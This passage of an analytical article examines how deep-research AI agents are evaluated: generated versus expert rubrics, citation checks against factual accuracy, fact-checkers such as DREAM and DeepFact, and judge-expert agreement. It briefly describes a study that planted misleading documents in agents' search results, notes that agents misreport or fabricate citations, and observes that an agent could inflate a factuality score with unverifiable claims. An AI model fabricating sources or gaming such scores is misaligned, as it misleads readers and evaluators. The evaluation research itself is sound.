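| GPT-OSS-120B | 84.7 | 56.4 | 28.3 | 52.0 |
| GPT-5.1 | 82.9 | 54.6 | 28.3 | 51.5 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 85.3 | 58.0 | 27.3 | 56.4 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 82.5 | 60.4 | 22.1 | 57.3 |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 84.2 | 59.3 | 24.9 | 56.9 |

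Random guessing would score 50 per cent. Every judge did better with a rubric it had written itself, but the human-written rubric added another 22 to 28 points. The gap is about as large for GPT-5.1 as for the much weaker GPT-4o mini, so better models don't automatically write better criteria.

Using more compute to generate rubrics didn't help either. When GPT-4o mini generated 32 rubrics per instruction instead of 4, its accuracy fell slightly, from 48.0 to 46.8 per cent. By contrast, Gemini 3 Flash reached 75.4 per cent with only two human criteria per instruction and 85.3 per cent with up to eight.

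Zhang and colleagues also compared the generated criteria with the human ones. Five methods of generating rubrics each reproduced between 26 and 54 per cent of the human criteria. The method that reproduced the most starts from general criteria that people selected. Between 54 and 76 per cent of the generated criteria matched no human one. Zhang and colleagues call these hallucinations, which is too harsh, since a criterion can be sensible even if the annotators didn't think of it.

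The omissions matter most when the right response is to question the task. One user asks what the savings will be on 120,000 over 30 years and gives no interest rate. The human-written rubric requires the answer to point out the missing rate and request it. The generated rubric checks the arithmetic, so it rewards an answer that assumes 3 per cent and penalises one that requests the rate. The same could happen in research if, for example, nobody has measured heat-pump savings in a region. A good report would include that fact, but a rubric that requires a percentage would favour a report with an invented one.

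RubricBench is limited as evidence about deep research because it contains no research reports. Its pairs are 36.5 per cent general chat, 23.9 per cent coding and 23.8 per cent science and mathematics, and the rest cover instruction-following and safety. Most of its rubrics have only four to six criteria. Zhang and colleagues also selected pairs that mislead judges, so the gap would probably be smaller on ordinary pairs.

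ResearchRubrics offers some evidence from research reports. When Sharma and colleagues had a model expand and rephrase the human criteria, a judge's agreement with human graders fell sharply. For Gemini's reports, the F1 score averaged over the possible verdicts was 0.73 with the original criteria, 0.76 with short examples added, and 0.56 with the model's rewrites. This shows only that rewriting changed how the judge applied the criteria. If the human verdicts were for the original wording, some disagreement was inevitable. A model that writes a whole rubric itself might do better or worse.

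Generated rubrics also vary with the model that writes them. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) describes research in which rubrics were consistent within one model but differed considerably between models. Changing the model that writes the rubrics may therefore change the test.

### Generated rubrics that look up the answers

The best evidence for generated rubrics comes from finance. In *FinAutoRubric* (Lee, Yun and colleagues, 2026), experts first write reusable guidance about evidence, calculations and how to allocate points. Models then draft criteria for 200 common types of task from this guidance rather than from general knowledge, and experts screen the drafts.

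For a new question, GPT-5.6 Sol searches the web, runs calculations and works out the values that a correct answer should contain. Claude Opus 5 reopens every source and recalculates every value. A program then checks the rubric against fixed rules and sends it to a person if it fails. No model sees the answers that the rubric will grade.

The team tested the method on three finance benchmarks that already had expert rubrics, with eight models answering each question. Kendall's tau measures how closely the generated and expert rubrics agree on the ranking of those answers. A generated criterion matches an expert one only if it requires the same thing and gives the same expected value.

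| Benchmark | Kendall's tau | Best tau from another generator | Mean score difference (points) | Expert criteria matched (%) | Best match from another generator (%) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| BigFinanceBench | 0.62 | 0.52 | 19.0 | 60.8 | 32.5 |
| FrontierFinance | 0.51 | 0.54 | 22.2 | 40.7 | 32.9 |
| Finance Agent Benchmark | 0.68 | 0.62 | 19.2 | 80.8 | 46.4 |

A tau of 0.62 means that, ignoring ties, the two rubrics put about 81 per cent of the pairs in the same order, which is enough to separate strong answers from weak ones. But the scores differ by about 20 points on average, so an answer that gets 70 under the expert rubric might easily get 50 under the generated one. A developer could use the generated rubrics to compare agents, but not to decide whether an agent meets a standard that experts set on their own scale.

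Most other generators could identify what the experts required. One of them, Qworld, covers 92 per cent of the criteria in BigFinanceBench if a match needs only the same requirement and not the same value, compared with 78 per cent for FinAutoRubric. Yet Qworld's rankings of answers agree least with the experts' on all three benchmarks. A criterion that requires a company's debt ratio without giving the figure can't distinguish a right answer from a plausible wrong one. In these tests, models often identified what to check but not the correct answer, whereas in RubricBench they often failed to identify what to check, perhaps because the finance questions usually specify what is required.

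Lee and colleagues also questioned whether expert rubrics should be the standard. Three analysts compared the expert and generated rubrics for 45 questions without being told which was which. They preferred the generated rubric in 107 of 135 judgements and the expert one in 21, with 7 ties. The analysts work for the company that developed the method, and they could tell the two formats apart, so the result probably somewhat overstates the generated rubrics' advantage.

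They also found errors in three of the 45 expert rubrics, and these are harder to dismiss. The rubric on Intel included the false claim that revenue from two of the company's divisions had declined in 2024. Both had grown, so an agent that got this right would have lost points.

The analysts also disagreed about what a rubric should reward. One wanted credit for every correct step of a calculation, so that an answer with a single mistake could still earn points, while another thought this gave too many points to answers that never reached a usable result. Both positions are reasonable, which suggests that experts don't always share one standard.

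It is hard to tell how much the experts' guidance contributed. Removing the bank of common tasks lowered tau on BigFinanceBench from 0.62 to 0.58, and removing the reviews lowered it to 0.52. But every version kept some of the guidance, so the tests don't show how the same models would do without any of it. Finance also suits the method because company filings settle many of the values, whereas no filing can settle a question like why heat-pump studies disagree.

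### How much one expert leaves out

*RubricAtlas* takes its criteria from many experts. A model breaks 3,079 Chinese financial reports into the questions they address and groups equivalent questions across reports. It sorts the reports into 99 types, such as studies of how oil and gas producers operate and create value. *RubricAtlas* usually drops questions that fewer than three reports of a type address. The rest become 8,160 yes-or-no checks that don't mention particular companies or conclusions.

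For example, 14 of 21 reports on oil and gas producers examine what advantage a firm has over comparable firms and whether that advantage can last. The checks require the agent to compare the firm with named competitors on like-for-like figures. If the agent uses an industry average instead, it gets no credit for the comparison.

A single expert report typically covers only 54 per cent of the questions that matter for its type of report, by the atlas's count. Three reports together cover 79 per cent on average, and ten cover 96 per cent.

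The choice of report also affects the scores. When the team graded ten agents using only the questions from the report behind each task, scores rose by 10.5 points on average. The resulting ranking had a tau of just 0.60 with the ranking from the full atlas, compared with 0.81 for random sets of the same number of questions.

This weakens the case for taking criteria from one expert article, as DeepResearch Bench II does. An agent that misses half of an article's points may have done poor research, or it may have chosen different points that another expert would accept. Review articles may vary less than financial reports, but the best agent's score of 56.1 per cent still does not measure the share of good research it manages. A rubric written by a single specialist has the same weakness.

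*RubricAtlas* has problems too. It counts how often analysts ask a question, which doesn't show how much the question matters, and it will leave out anything a whole profession neglects. One author checked 297 of the model's groupings and found 78 per cent of them fully faithful to the source. The atlas's checks test whether an analysis is present, not whether it is right. The study didn't compare the mined criteria with rubrics that a model wrote for each task, so it doesn't show which are better.

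### Dividing the work

Expert rubrics take a long time to write, and they go out of date. At 28 hours per task, writing rubrics by hand for DeepResearch Arena's 10,000 tasks would take 280,000 hours. By contrast, FinAutoRubric allows its models at most 110 minutes per question, and Huang and colleagues built their Wikipedia criteria automatically. A rubric that gives last year's market size also has to be updated this year. *DRACO* (2026), a benchmark based on requests to Perplexity's research agent, addresses this problem with a largely automatic process for making new tasks, which people check at the end.

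The cost of experts also limits how many fields a benchmark covers. Specialists are hard to recruit, so ResearcherBench covers only AI and FrontierScience only three sciences, while ResearchRubrics covers nine categories by using generalists.

A model that generates rubrics may leave the same criterion, such as one about the weather or missing data, out of thousands of them, and agents built on similar models are likely to make the same omission. An expert who misreads Intel's accounts spoils only one rubric. Isolated mistakes like this partly average out over a large benchmark, but repeated omissions don't, and they can't be detected from the scores.

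A mixed process is easiest to defend when experts decide what a good report must do and models fill in facts that can be checked against sources. The experts should write the essential criteria before they see a model's draft, which avoids the anchoring that worries Sharma and colleagues. A model can then look up dates, figures and study results, cite a source for each, and update them later. *LifeSearch* has experts label each of its 4,014 criteria as objective or subjective and as essential or desirable. An evaluator could use similar labels to decide which criteria to leave to a model.

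Experts can also set the framework once instead of writing every rubric, as in *DEER*, which organises its criteria under seven dimensions that experts developed. Another option is to train a model to write rubrics, using people's preferences between reports. *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* found that rubrics from such a model were better for training a research agent than GPT-5's rubrics or a general set that people had written. But the paper did not compare them with criteria that experts had tailored to each task, and it measured success on DeepResearch Bench, where a model writes the detailed criteria.

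Evaluators should test whichever division they choose on their own tasks. For a benchmark of 200 tasks, several specialists could independently write rubrics for 20. The evaluators would then check how many of the specialists' essential criteria also appear in the mixed process's rubrics, and whether both sets of rubrics rank the agents in the same order. A high rank correlation wouldn't make up for missing essential criteria, because the agents might all fail those criteria and still rank in the same order.

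Specialists should still write the essential criteria for questions that may have no answer yet, or where the main difficulty is seeing that the usual method doesn't apply. RubricBench suggests that models are weakest at writing criteria for these questions, and no later result shows that they have caught up with specialists.

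## Can checks against cited sources detect false claims?

An expert's rubric can require a report to give the typical saving from a heat pump, but someone still has to check whether the figure is right. Most of the factual checks described so far compare a claim like this with the page the agent cites. They can catch an agent misreporting its source, but not repeating an error in it.

Suppose a report claims that heat pumps can't heat a house below −5 °C, and cites an installer's page from 2005 that makes the same claim. The citation is perfectly faithful, but many heat pumps now on sale work in much colder weather. The reverse also happens. *Deep FinResearch Bench* (2026), a benchmark for investment research, describes a report that gave the correct price for Synopsys's takeover of Ansys and cited a web page that had never existed. Truth and support can combine in four ways:

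| | Cited page supports the claim | Cited page doesn't support the claim |
|---|---|---|
| True claim | A trial's sample size, copied correctly | Synopsys bought Ansys for $35 billion (the page never existed) |
| False claim | Heat pumps can't heat a house below −5 °C (the page is out of date) | The UK competition regulator closed its Amazon investigation in February (the page gives 3 November) |

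Checking citation faithfulness shows whether the cited source supports a claim (the columns of this table), but not whether the claim is true (the rows), which a reader needs to know to judge a report's accuracy.

Checking citations is still worthwhile, because agents often misreport their sources. In *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) tested 14 models on research questions. GPT-5.4's links all worked and 93.7 per cent led to relevant pages, but the pages supported only 47.7 per cent of its claims. The best model, Claude Opus 4.5, reached 76.8 per cent. The share of supported claims fell with more searching, from 79 to 17 per cent for GPT-5.4 and from 80 to 58 per cent for Claude Opus 4.6 as the limit on tool calls rose from 2 to 150.

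Some of these failures may come from the method, which applies a citation at the end of a passage to all the uncited sentences before it. Onweller and colleagues call the measure "factual accuracy", but it tests faithfulness to the source, because their judge compares each claim only with the cited page.

### An evaluator that does its own research

Ben Avraham and colleagues argue that an evaluator needs the same kinds of tools as the agent it grades, a principle they call capability parity. An evaluator that can't search has only the report, any pages it receives and what it learned in training, so it can't tell whether a law has changed since it was trained. Their framework, DREAM, applies four fixed measures to every task and two adaptive ones that a model creates for each question.

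The fixed measures are writing quality, the reputation of the cited websites, citation integrity and factuality. Citation integrity is the harmonic mean of the share of claims that have a citation and the degree to which the cited pages support those claims. If an agent cites sources for 80 per cent of its claims but the sources provide only 15 per cent support, its citation integrity is 2 × 0.80 × 0.15 / (0.80 + 0.15) = 0.25.

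Factuality ignores the report's citations. A model picks the 30 most important factual claims and writes neutral search queries for each. To check a claim that inflation fell to 2 per cent, for example, it searches for the current inflation rate, because a search for "inflation fell to 2 per cent" would favour pages that agree. It then goes through the results twice, once for passages that support the claim and once for passages that contradict it. A judge weighs both sets and labels the claim supported, partially supported, contradicted or unverifiable. The score is

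factuality = (supported + 0.5 × partially supported) / (supported + partially supported + contradicted).

The formula excludes unverifiable claims. A report with 15 supported claims, 4 partially supported, 3 contradicted and 8 unverifiable scores 17/22, or 0.77. An agent could therefore protect its score by making claims that nobody can check.

For the adaptive measures, a model with access to web search, scientific papers and code repositories researches the question before it sees any report. It turns the essential facts into yes-or-no questions about the report, and the coverage score is the share answered yes. For a research question about TikTok's legal status in the United States, one of these is whether the report gives 23 January 2026 as the deadline for selling the American business.

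The model also writes harder questions about the report's reasoning, each with a plan for checking the answer. For the heat-pump report, a plan might be to extract the explanation for the missing savings, find field studies the report doesn't cite, and see whether the explanation fits them. Another agent carries out the plan. It starts from 10 points and deducts for logical gaps, unsupported inferences and ignored counter-evidence.

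### Testing DREAM with planted faults

In the first of four experiments, Ben Avraham and colleagues wrote 15 pairs of claims, one true and one false, and cited a page that supported each claim. One false claim was that drivers must change their engine oil every 3,000 miles, a rule that modern oils have made obsolete. They then gradually replaced the true claims with the false ones. The score from FACT, the citation check in DeepResearch Bench, stayed at about 100 per cent even when every claim was false, while DREAM's factuality score fell almost in proportion to the number of false claims.

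FACT's result was almost guaranteed, because the team chose pages that would pass a citation check. The experiment shows that citation checks can miss false claims, but not how often this happens in real reports. It is also weak evidence that the evaluator needs to search. The team didn't test a judge without search, and a model could reject many of the false claims from memory because they are famous myths, such as a flat Earth and staged Moon landings.

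Some pairs are also less clear-cut than their labels. One contrasts a 2019 estimate that 46 per cent of bitcoin transactions involve illegal activity with a figure of under 1 per cent. But the second figure is the illicit share of all cryptocurrency volume, so the two don't measure the same thing. Checking a source's reputation wouldn't always help either. The page that supports a false claim about knuckle-cracking and arthritis is on the US National Institutes of Health website.

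The second experiment used 20 questions whose answers change quickly. For each question, an agent wrote one report using information from December 2025 and two more using search results that ended at the start of 2025 and the start of 2024. Scores on RACE, the quality measure from DeepResearch Bench, barely differed between the December 2025 reports and those limited to results from before 2025.

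| Average score | Current report | Information to January 2025 | Information to January 2024 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| RACE comprehensiveness | 50.02 | 50.04 | 44.81 |
| RACE insight | 50.54 | 48.78 | 41.68 |
| DREAM coverage | 79.35 | 44.80 | 22.34 |

The near-identical comprehensiveness scores are partly due to one question about an American bitcoin reserve, on which the outdated report scored 79.21 and the current one 48.34. Without that question, the outdated reports' average falls from 50.1 to 48.5, which is still a tiny penalty for missing a year of news. The penalty is so small because of how RACE's criteria are written. Its criterion for the TikTok question requires the exact initial deadline and any extensions but doesn't give the dates, so an old report can appear to satisfy it. DREAM's criteria include the dates.

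Criteria like these go out of date quickly. Another TikTok criterion is whether the report conveys that about a month remains, which would be wrong a few weeks later. The coverage score also doesn't distinguish a missing deadline from a wrong one, since both get a "no". DREAM's criteria differ from RACE's in several ways, so the experiment doesn't show how RACE would have performed if the only change had been to give search to the model that wrote its criteria.

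In the third experiment, the agent wrote a sound report and a flawed one on each of 10 questions. The flawed reports were just as fluent but had faults such as circular arguments and cherry-picked evidence. They scored about 9 per cent lower than the sound ones on RACE and 40 per cent lower on DREAM's reasoning measure. Several flawed reports even scored higher on RACE than their sound counterparts.

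RACE's formula narrows the gaps between reports' scores, which explains part of the difference. If a sound report scores 50 and its flawed version scores 9 per cent less, the judge's underlying total for the flawed one is about 17 per cent lower. Measured by those totals, DREAM was still more sensitive, but about twice as sensitive rather than four times. Neither figure predicts how well the measures would find an agent's natural mistakes, because the test used only 10 questions and the researchers planted the faults themselves.

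In the last experiment, people rated the adaptive criteria from 0 to 1 on qualities such as relevance, clarity and verifiability.

| How the model wrote the criteria | Coverage criteria | Reasoning criteria |
|---|---:|---:|
| In one step, without search | 0.79 | 0.70 |
| In several steps, without search | 0.83 | 0.84 |
| In several steps, with search | 0.92 | 0.93 |

Search made the largest difference to whether people could verify the coverage criteria, raising that rating from 0.75 to 0.91. Working in several steps helped more than search did for the reasoning criteria. But the raters judged only the criteria the model had written, so a high rating doesn't mean the model included everything important. *RubricBench* found that missing important criteria was the main weakness of generated rubrics.

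Ben Avraham and colleagues compared DREAM with RACE and FACT, but not with DeepResearch Arena's scores. KAE, the Arena's factual score, would probably miss false claims that the cited pages support, as FACT does, because it also relies on the pages the agent cites. ACE, the Arena's quality score, might be better at detecting myths, but its judge has no way to check for recent changes, such as a deadline that moved last month.

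DREAM's results for three open-source agents suggest that in real reports, too, greater faithfulness to cited sources does not always mean greater factual accuracy. LangChain's agent had the best citation integrity, 15.9 out of 100, but the worst factuality, 44.6. Smolagents' agent scored only 4.8 for citation integrity, mainly because it rarely cited anything, but had the best factuality, 58.2. On one of the three sets of tasks, the team repeated the grading with two other judge models, and the agents' factuality ranking did not change. The source-reputation score was much less stable. Smolagents' score rose from 9.4 to 60.7 when DeepSeek-V3.2 replaced Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the judge.

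### Checking claims without citations

*DeepResearchEval* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea on a larger scale. Its fact-checker splits a report into parts, extracts statements about things such as numbers, dates and events, and searches for evidence on each one, whether or not it has a citation. It then labels each statement right, wrong or unknown, and a statement that mixes accurate and inaccurate content counts as wrong.

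The main score is the number of right statements divided by the number checked, so unknowns count against the agent. The report that scored 0.77 on DREAM's formula would score 15/30, or 0.50, on this one if partially supported claims counted as wrong or unknown. Two evaluators could therefore describe the same report as 77 per cent and 50 per cent factual, and neither formula is obviously correct.

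The team collected 100 reports from each of nine systems in 2025. A separate judge graded quality, with instructions to ignore factual accuracy.

| System | Quality (out of 10) | Statements per report | Right (%) | Wrong (%) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 8.51 | 87.0 | 76.6 | 4.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 7.53 | 57.3 | 60.7 | 10.8 |
| OpenAI | 7.28 | 46.0 | 76.2 | 5.9 |
| Qwen3-235B | 7.17 | 37.5 | 72.4 | 9.0 |
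| Doubao | 7.06 | 80.8 | 69.5 | 9.2 |
| Grok 4 | 6.92 | 47.2 | 61.8 | 11.5 |
| Perplexity | 6.86 | 61.3 | 58.9 | 14.8 |
| Manus | 5.95 | 57.9 | 82.3 | 3.9 |
| DeepSeek | 5.25 | 25.1 | 76.4 | 7.2 |

Across nine systems, the Spearman correlation between quality and the share of correct statements is −0.08. Claude ranked second for quality and eighth for accuracy, while Manus ranked eighth for quality and first for accuracy. This is better evidence for keeping the two scores separate than DeepResearch Arena's own results, because the accuracy score here is based on thousands of statements per system, while DeepResearch Arena's factual score may be based on very few key points. But nine systems are too few to rule out a moderate correlation, and the result depends on the fact-checker being about equally reliable for all of them.

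To test the fact-checker, four experts labelled 80 statements, and their verdicts matched the checker's on 73 per cent of them. Another expert, with help from GPT-5.2, reviewed 20 of the disagreements and judged the checker right in 70 per cent of them. In one case, the experts had accepted a claim that DeepSeek trained a model with "2,788M" hours of computing, when the real figure was 2.788 million, one-thousandth of that. But the checker ran on GPT-5-mini, and a reviewer using a related model may make some of the same mistakes.

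The review also shows how easily an evaluator who is meant to judge whether a claim is true can end up judging only whether its source supports it. One claim was that basic AI systems for sorting patients by urgency cost $50,000 to $200,000. The checker marked it as unknown because other sources gave different ranges and none was authoritative. The reviewer overruled the checker because the original source contained those figures. That makes the citation faithful, but it doesn't establish what such systems usually cost.

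### How accurate are the fact-checkers?

Experts make many mistakes on difficult claims too. For *DeepFact* (Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026), specialists with PhD-level training checked claims from reports in their own fields. The researchers hid 143 claims with known answers among these, and 120 of the 143 contained planted errors. The specialists got 60.8 per cent of the hidden claims right. Rejecting every hidden claim unread would have scored 84 per cent, so the specialists must have been much too trusting. They missed at least 33 of the 120 errors.

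The specialists did far better at reviewing an AI agent's work. In each of three further rounds, they compared the existing verdict with an agent's new verdict and evidence, and kept whichever verdict had the stronger case. Their accuracy rose to 90.9 per cent. They didn't simply defer to the agent, because in the first of these rounds, when a specialist had been right and the agent was wrong, the specialist kept the correct verdict about five times out of six.

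*DeepFact* also tested automated checkers on 621 claims, including the hidden ones. About 59 per cent of the claims were supported, so a checker that accepted every claim would score about 59 per cent. Four older checkers, designed for simple facts and mostly reliant on search snippets, did no better. GPT-Researcher, a general research agent, reached 69.1 per cent, but a third of the claims it accepted were unsupported. The team's own checker, DeepFact-Eval, reads whole documents and generates follow-up questions about them. It scored 83.4 per cent with GPT-4.1 and 87.2 per cent with GPT-5. Its lead may be somewhat inflated, because specialists had used its verdicts to revise the benchmark's answers.

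Errors of this size distort the scores. The published figures imply that DeepFact-Eval with GPT-4.1 accepts about 88 per cent of supported claims and 21 per cent of unsupported ones. A report with 90 per cent true claims would therefore score about 81 per cent (0.90 × 0.88 + 0.10 × 0.21), and one with 70 per cent true claims would score about 68 per cent. The two reports would still be ranked correctly, but the gap between them would shrink from 20 points to 13. An evaluator who knows the two error rates can correct for this, as long as they are the same for every agent.

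Newer models still have this problem. In *Beyond fabrication* (2026), Claude Opus 5.5 checked whether numbers in AI-written papers could be traced to the underlying results. Its agreement with human labels had a kappa of 0.55, compared with 0.89 between two people. When the model and a strict rule-based program both accepted a number, they were right 51 times out of 52. But only about half of the traceable numbers were accepted by both, so people would have to check the rest.

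Accurate checking is also expensive. DeepFact-Eval cost $1.16 per claim with GPT-4.1, or about $100 for a Gemini report with 87 statements. Checking claims in groups of ten cut the cost to $0.21 per claim, but accuracy fell to 76.3 per cent.

### When the evaluator finds the same mistake

An evaluator that uses the same tools as the agent can repeat the agent's errors. In *Is Deep Research Reliable?*, Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026) wrote documents that supported false conclusions and placed them among the search results of research agents. None of the reports adopted the false conclusion without such a document, but 54.7 per cent did when one was present. The researchers then had a second agent check the finished reports claim by claim, using the same model and search results. In these tests, between 60 and 76 per cent of reports, depending on the model, had adopted the false conclusion before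 the check, and between 20 and 58 per cent still contained it afterwards.

Models from the same study had correctly identified every one of these documents as misleading when their only task was to verify it. A dedicated fact-checker can therefore catch what an agent misses while doing research, but it needs evidence from other sources, and being as capable as the agent doesn't guarantee that it will have that evidence.

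A checker can fail to find the evidence or misjudge it. In *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?*, Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026) gave a small model 293 general claims to check. Its accuracy was 17 to 29 points lower when it had to search full collections of documents than when it had a small set chosen to contain the evidence, and letting an agent direct the search didn't recover the loss. Even with the small sets, the system wrongly reported a lack of evidence for 34 claims, although it had been given the complete evidence for 33 of them. A larger model might make fewer of these mistakes, but a verdict of "unknown" can mean that the checker failed rather than that the claim is doubtful.

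Search results also change over time. *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026) repeated 2,000 queries from each of two question sets after about three months. On average, fewer than half of the top three pages were the same, even ignoring their order. The quality of the evidence changed much less. Still, two agents graded months apart may face different evidence, so a small gap between their scores could come from changes in the search results rather than a difference in ability.

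### What a claim of factual accuracy requires

An evaluator who checks only cited pages can report how faithfully an agent uses its sources. To call a report accurate, the evaluator must sample from all its factual claims, including those without citations, and compare them with evidence that the agent didn't choose. *DailyReport* (2026), a benchmark for everyday search tasks, comes close to this. Its checker tests a claim against both the cited page and other sources it finds, and separately records whether the claim matches its citation.

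The other evidence also has to be independent. Ten articles that repeat one manufacturer's press release count as a single source for heat-pump savings, and the trial's own data would be worth more than all of them. The survey *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) found no benchmark that follows a claim from its citation to the source passage and the reliability of the source. DREAM measures most of these things but averages each separately, so you can't tell from its scores whether a particular false claim came from an unreliable source or a misreading of a reliable one.

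The evaluator should also set the date on which a claim has to be true and save the pages used to check it, so that others can review the verdict after the web has changed. The results should give the shares of supported, contradicted and unverifiable claims, because a single percentage depends on how the unverifiable ones are counted. *MiroEval* (2026), from the AI developer MiroMind, adds a label for claims on which sources conflict, which suits research better than forcing a verdict when two field studies disagree.

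The evaluator should publish the checker's error rates, measured on claims of similar difficulty with known answers. The hidden claims in *DeepFact* are a good model. Specialists can then review disputed verdicts and the claims on which a report's conclusions depend, instead of checking every sentence.

Even the best search will leave some claims unsettled. If an agent proposes a new explanation for the missing heat-pump savings, there may be no published evidence for or against it. A fact-checker should label it untested and leave it out of the accuracy score, since counting it as an error would penalise agents for proposing new explanations.

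## Do the scores agree with expert judgement?

Evaluators can test a fact-checker on claims with known answers, but they have no answer key for how well a report reconciles its sources or whether it proposes a sensible experiment. They therefore compare a model judge's scores with experts' opinions. Close agreement might show that a benchmark ranks agents in the right order, that it grades a single report correctly, or that it measures research competence. A benchmark can rank agents correctly but grade single reports unreliably, and even one that ranks and grades correctly may be measuring something other than research competence.

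### DeepResearch Arena's own check

Wan and colleagues took a random sample of tasks, had three annotators rate each response independently, and compared the average rating with the automatic scores. The factual score had a Spearman correlation of 0.84 and a Kendall's tau of 0.68 with the human ratings, and the checklist score had a Spearman correlation of 0.81 and a Kendall's tau of 0.65. In the paper's example, people gave a response to the hypergraph task 4.5 out of 10, and its checklist score was 4.35.

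The annotators were told to use the same criteria as the automatic evaluation, so the test shows that Gemini 2.5 Flash applies a checklist much as people would. If the checklist leaves out something important, the annotators leave it out too and the correlation stays high.

Wan and colleagues don't state the sample size. With 20 responses, a correlation of 0.81 would have a 95 per cent confidence interval of roughly 0.57 to 0.92, and with 200 it would be roughly 0.76 to 0.85. It would also help to know which systems wrote the responses, because agreement is easy when a sample mixes very weak and very strong reports.

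Averaging three annotators also raises the correlation. If any two annotators' ratings correlate at 0.5, the average of three has a reliability of 3 × 0.5 / (1 + 2 × 0.5) = 0.75. A judge that correlates at 0.66 with one annotator would then correlate at about 0.66 × √(0.75/0.5) = 0.81 with the average. Comparing the judge with the average is legitimate because the average is a better standard than any one annotator, but 0.81 probably overstates how closely the checklist would match a single expert.

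### What experts prefer without a rubric

Hwang, Naik and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation*, set a harder test by asking experts which reports they preferred and leaving the standard to them. They were checking ScholarQA-CS2, a benchmark of real users' questions about computer science. It scores a report on four measures and averages them:

- Answer recall is the share of necessary points that the report covers.
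- Answer relevance is the share of paragraphs that address the question.
- Citation precision is the share of citations that support their claims at least partly.
- Citation recall is the share of claims that their citations fully support.

This is a hybrid evaluation that takes a simple average of its two halves. Claude Opus 4 compiles the list of necessary points, and Gemini 2.5 Flash applies all four measures.

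Five experts, four of them with doctorates, read three reports at a time, drawn from six systems, and awarded gold, silver and bronze medals, with ties allowed. Each comparison took 45 to 50 minutes. The 200 questions produced 600 pairs of reports, and two experts judged each pair.

The two experts agreed on 55.0 per cent of the pairs. They could also declare a tie, so two people guessing evenly among the three verdicts would agree only a third of the time. In many of the disagreements, one expert declared a tie and the other picked a winner. Hwang and colleagues write that agreement rises to 82.9 per cent with half credit for these cases. That can't be right, because half credit for all the remaining 45 per cent would bring the total only to 77.5 per cent. Full credit would explain the figure, and would mean that the experts picked opposite winners for about 17 per cent of the pairs.

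ScholarQA-CS2's average score agreed with the experts almost as often as they agreed with each other.

| Score compared with experts' preferences | All pairs (%) | Pairs on which the experts agreed (%) |
|---|---:|---:|
| Average of the four measures | 51.6 | 62.4 |
| Answer recall | 47.3 | 54.3 |
| Citation precision | 42.3 | 59.0 |
| Citation recall | 41.9 | 58.4 |
| Answer relevance | 34.5 | 35.2 |

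The average did better than any single measure, which directly supports combining citation checks with a content rubric. The support is modest, because the average beat answer recall by only 4.3 points, and averaging cancels some random error even when all the measures track the same quality. The comparison also doesn't show that equal weights are best.

The experts weighed the qualities differently. Hwang and colleagues compared each expert's medals with the same expert's scores on the four measures. One expert's preferences followed relevance and recall most closely, while another's followed citation recall and relevance, so no single set of weights would match both.

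### Ranking agents and grading one report

When averaged over many questions, ScholarQA-CS2's scores gave a ranking of the six systems that agreed with the experts' ranking at a Kendall's tau of 0.40. For single reports, tau was 0.25. Random error would produce a gap in this direction, because averaging cancels out some of it. Suppose a judge picks the better system's report 60 per cent of the time, which is poor for grading one report. If its errors are independent, the better system still has about a 97 per cent chance of winning most of 100 comparisons.

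Hwang and colleagues conclude that experts' overall preferences are a useful check on how a benchmark ranks systems but not on how it scores individual reports. The claim about individual reports is well supported, but the claim about rankings is less so, because with six systems tau has to reach about 0.87 to be significant at the 5 per cent level.

Adding more questions would not remove errors that always go in the same direction. The experts ranked Elicit fifth of the six systems, while the benchmark ranked it second. Without Elicit, tau for the ranking rises from 0.40 to 0.70. Hwang and colleagues suspect that converting every report to a common format made Elicit's reports harder to read than its designers intended. They may be right, but they found this explanation after seeing the result, so 0.40 is the safer figure.

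Agreement also depends heavily on which systems an evaluator compares. The benchmark agreed with the experts on 83.7 per cent of pairs for the two most different systems in the study, but on only 43.4 per cent for the two best, which were close in quality. The experts' agreement with each other fell too, from 73.1 to 55.3 per cent. DeepResearch Bench's figure of 71.3 per cent comes from four systems, on which experts agreed with each other 68.4 per cent of the time, so it doesn't show that DeepResearch Bench has a better judge than ScholarQA-CS2. Agreement is lowest when reports are similar in quality, which is when a developer choosing between two strong agents most needs it.

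### Asking experts about one quality at a time

A low match between preferences and answer recall could mean that the judge measures recall badly, or that experts care about other things. To find out which, Hwang and colleagues had five experts score the four measures themselves. In one round, four of the experts chose existing questions in or near their own fields. In the other, all five wrote new questions on topics they knew very well, often from their own research.

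| Comparison with the judge | Questions near the expert's field (%) | Questions the expert wrote (%) |
|---|---:|---:|
| Overall preference against average score | 65.0 | 57.3 |
| Expert's average against judge's average | 66.7 | 58.7 |
| Answer recall | 58.3 | 60.0 |
| Answer relevance | 43.3 | 54.7 |
| Citation precision | 50.0 | 50.7 |
| Citation recall | 63.3 | 53.3 |

In these two rounds, the judge's answer recall score matched experts' overall preferences for only about 25 per cent of pairs, but it matched their ratings of recall for about 60 per cent. The judge was therefore measuring something experts recognised as coverage, but coverage didn't decide which report they preferred. An evaluator who compared the score only with preferences would have rejected a fairly good measure of recall.

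Hwang and colleagues also argue that the judge is closer to a general researcher than to a specialist. This hypothesis is reasonable but needs a larger test. The overall figures suggest this, and specialists plausibly notice problems the judge can't detect. But the two rounds had only 60 and 75 pairs, so the 7.7-point gap in the first row has a margin of error of about ±16 points. The rounds also used different questions, one system had changed between them, and answer relevance showed the opposite pattern.

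Experts took a second look at 151 passages where the judge had disagreed with them about relevance, and saw the judge's reasoning when it was available. They insisted on their own answer only 15 to 17 per cent of the time. They were more likely to switch to the judge's answer on questions near their field, and more likely to call the difference subjective on their own questions. This doesn't prove that the judge was right, because a persuasive explanation can lead experts to abandon a correct verdict as well as an incorrect one.

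In the first citation test, experts and the judge had often picked different claims to check, so Hwang and colleagues gave 15 researchers 80 claims that the judge had already assessed. Agreement on whether the citations fully supported a claim rose to 69 per cent. In 85 per cent of the disagreements, the judge rated the claim as fully supported and the researcher did not. Citation scores from such a judge are therefore probably too high.

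### Applying a criterion and choosing it

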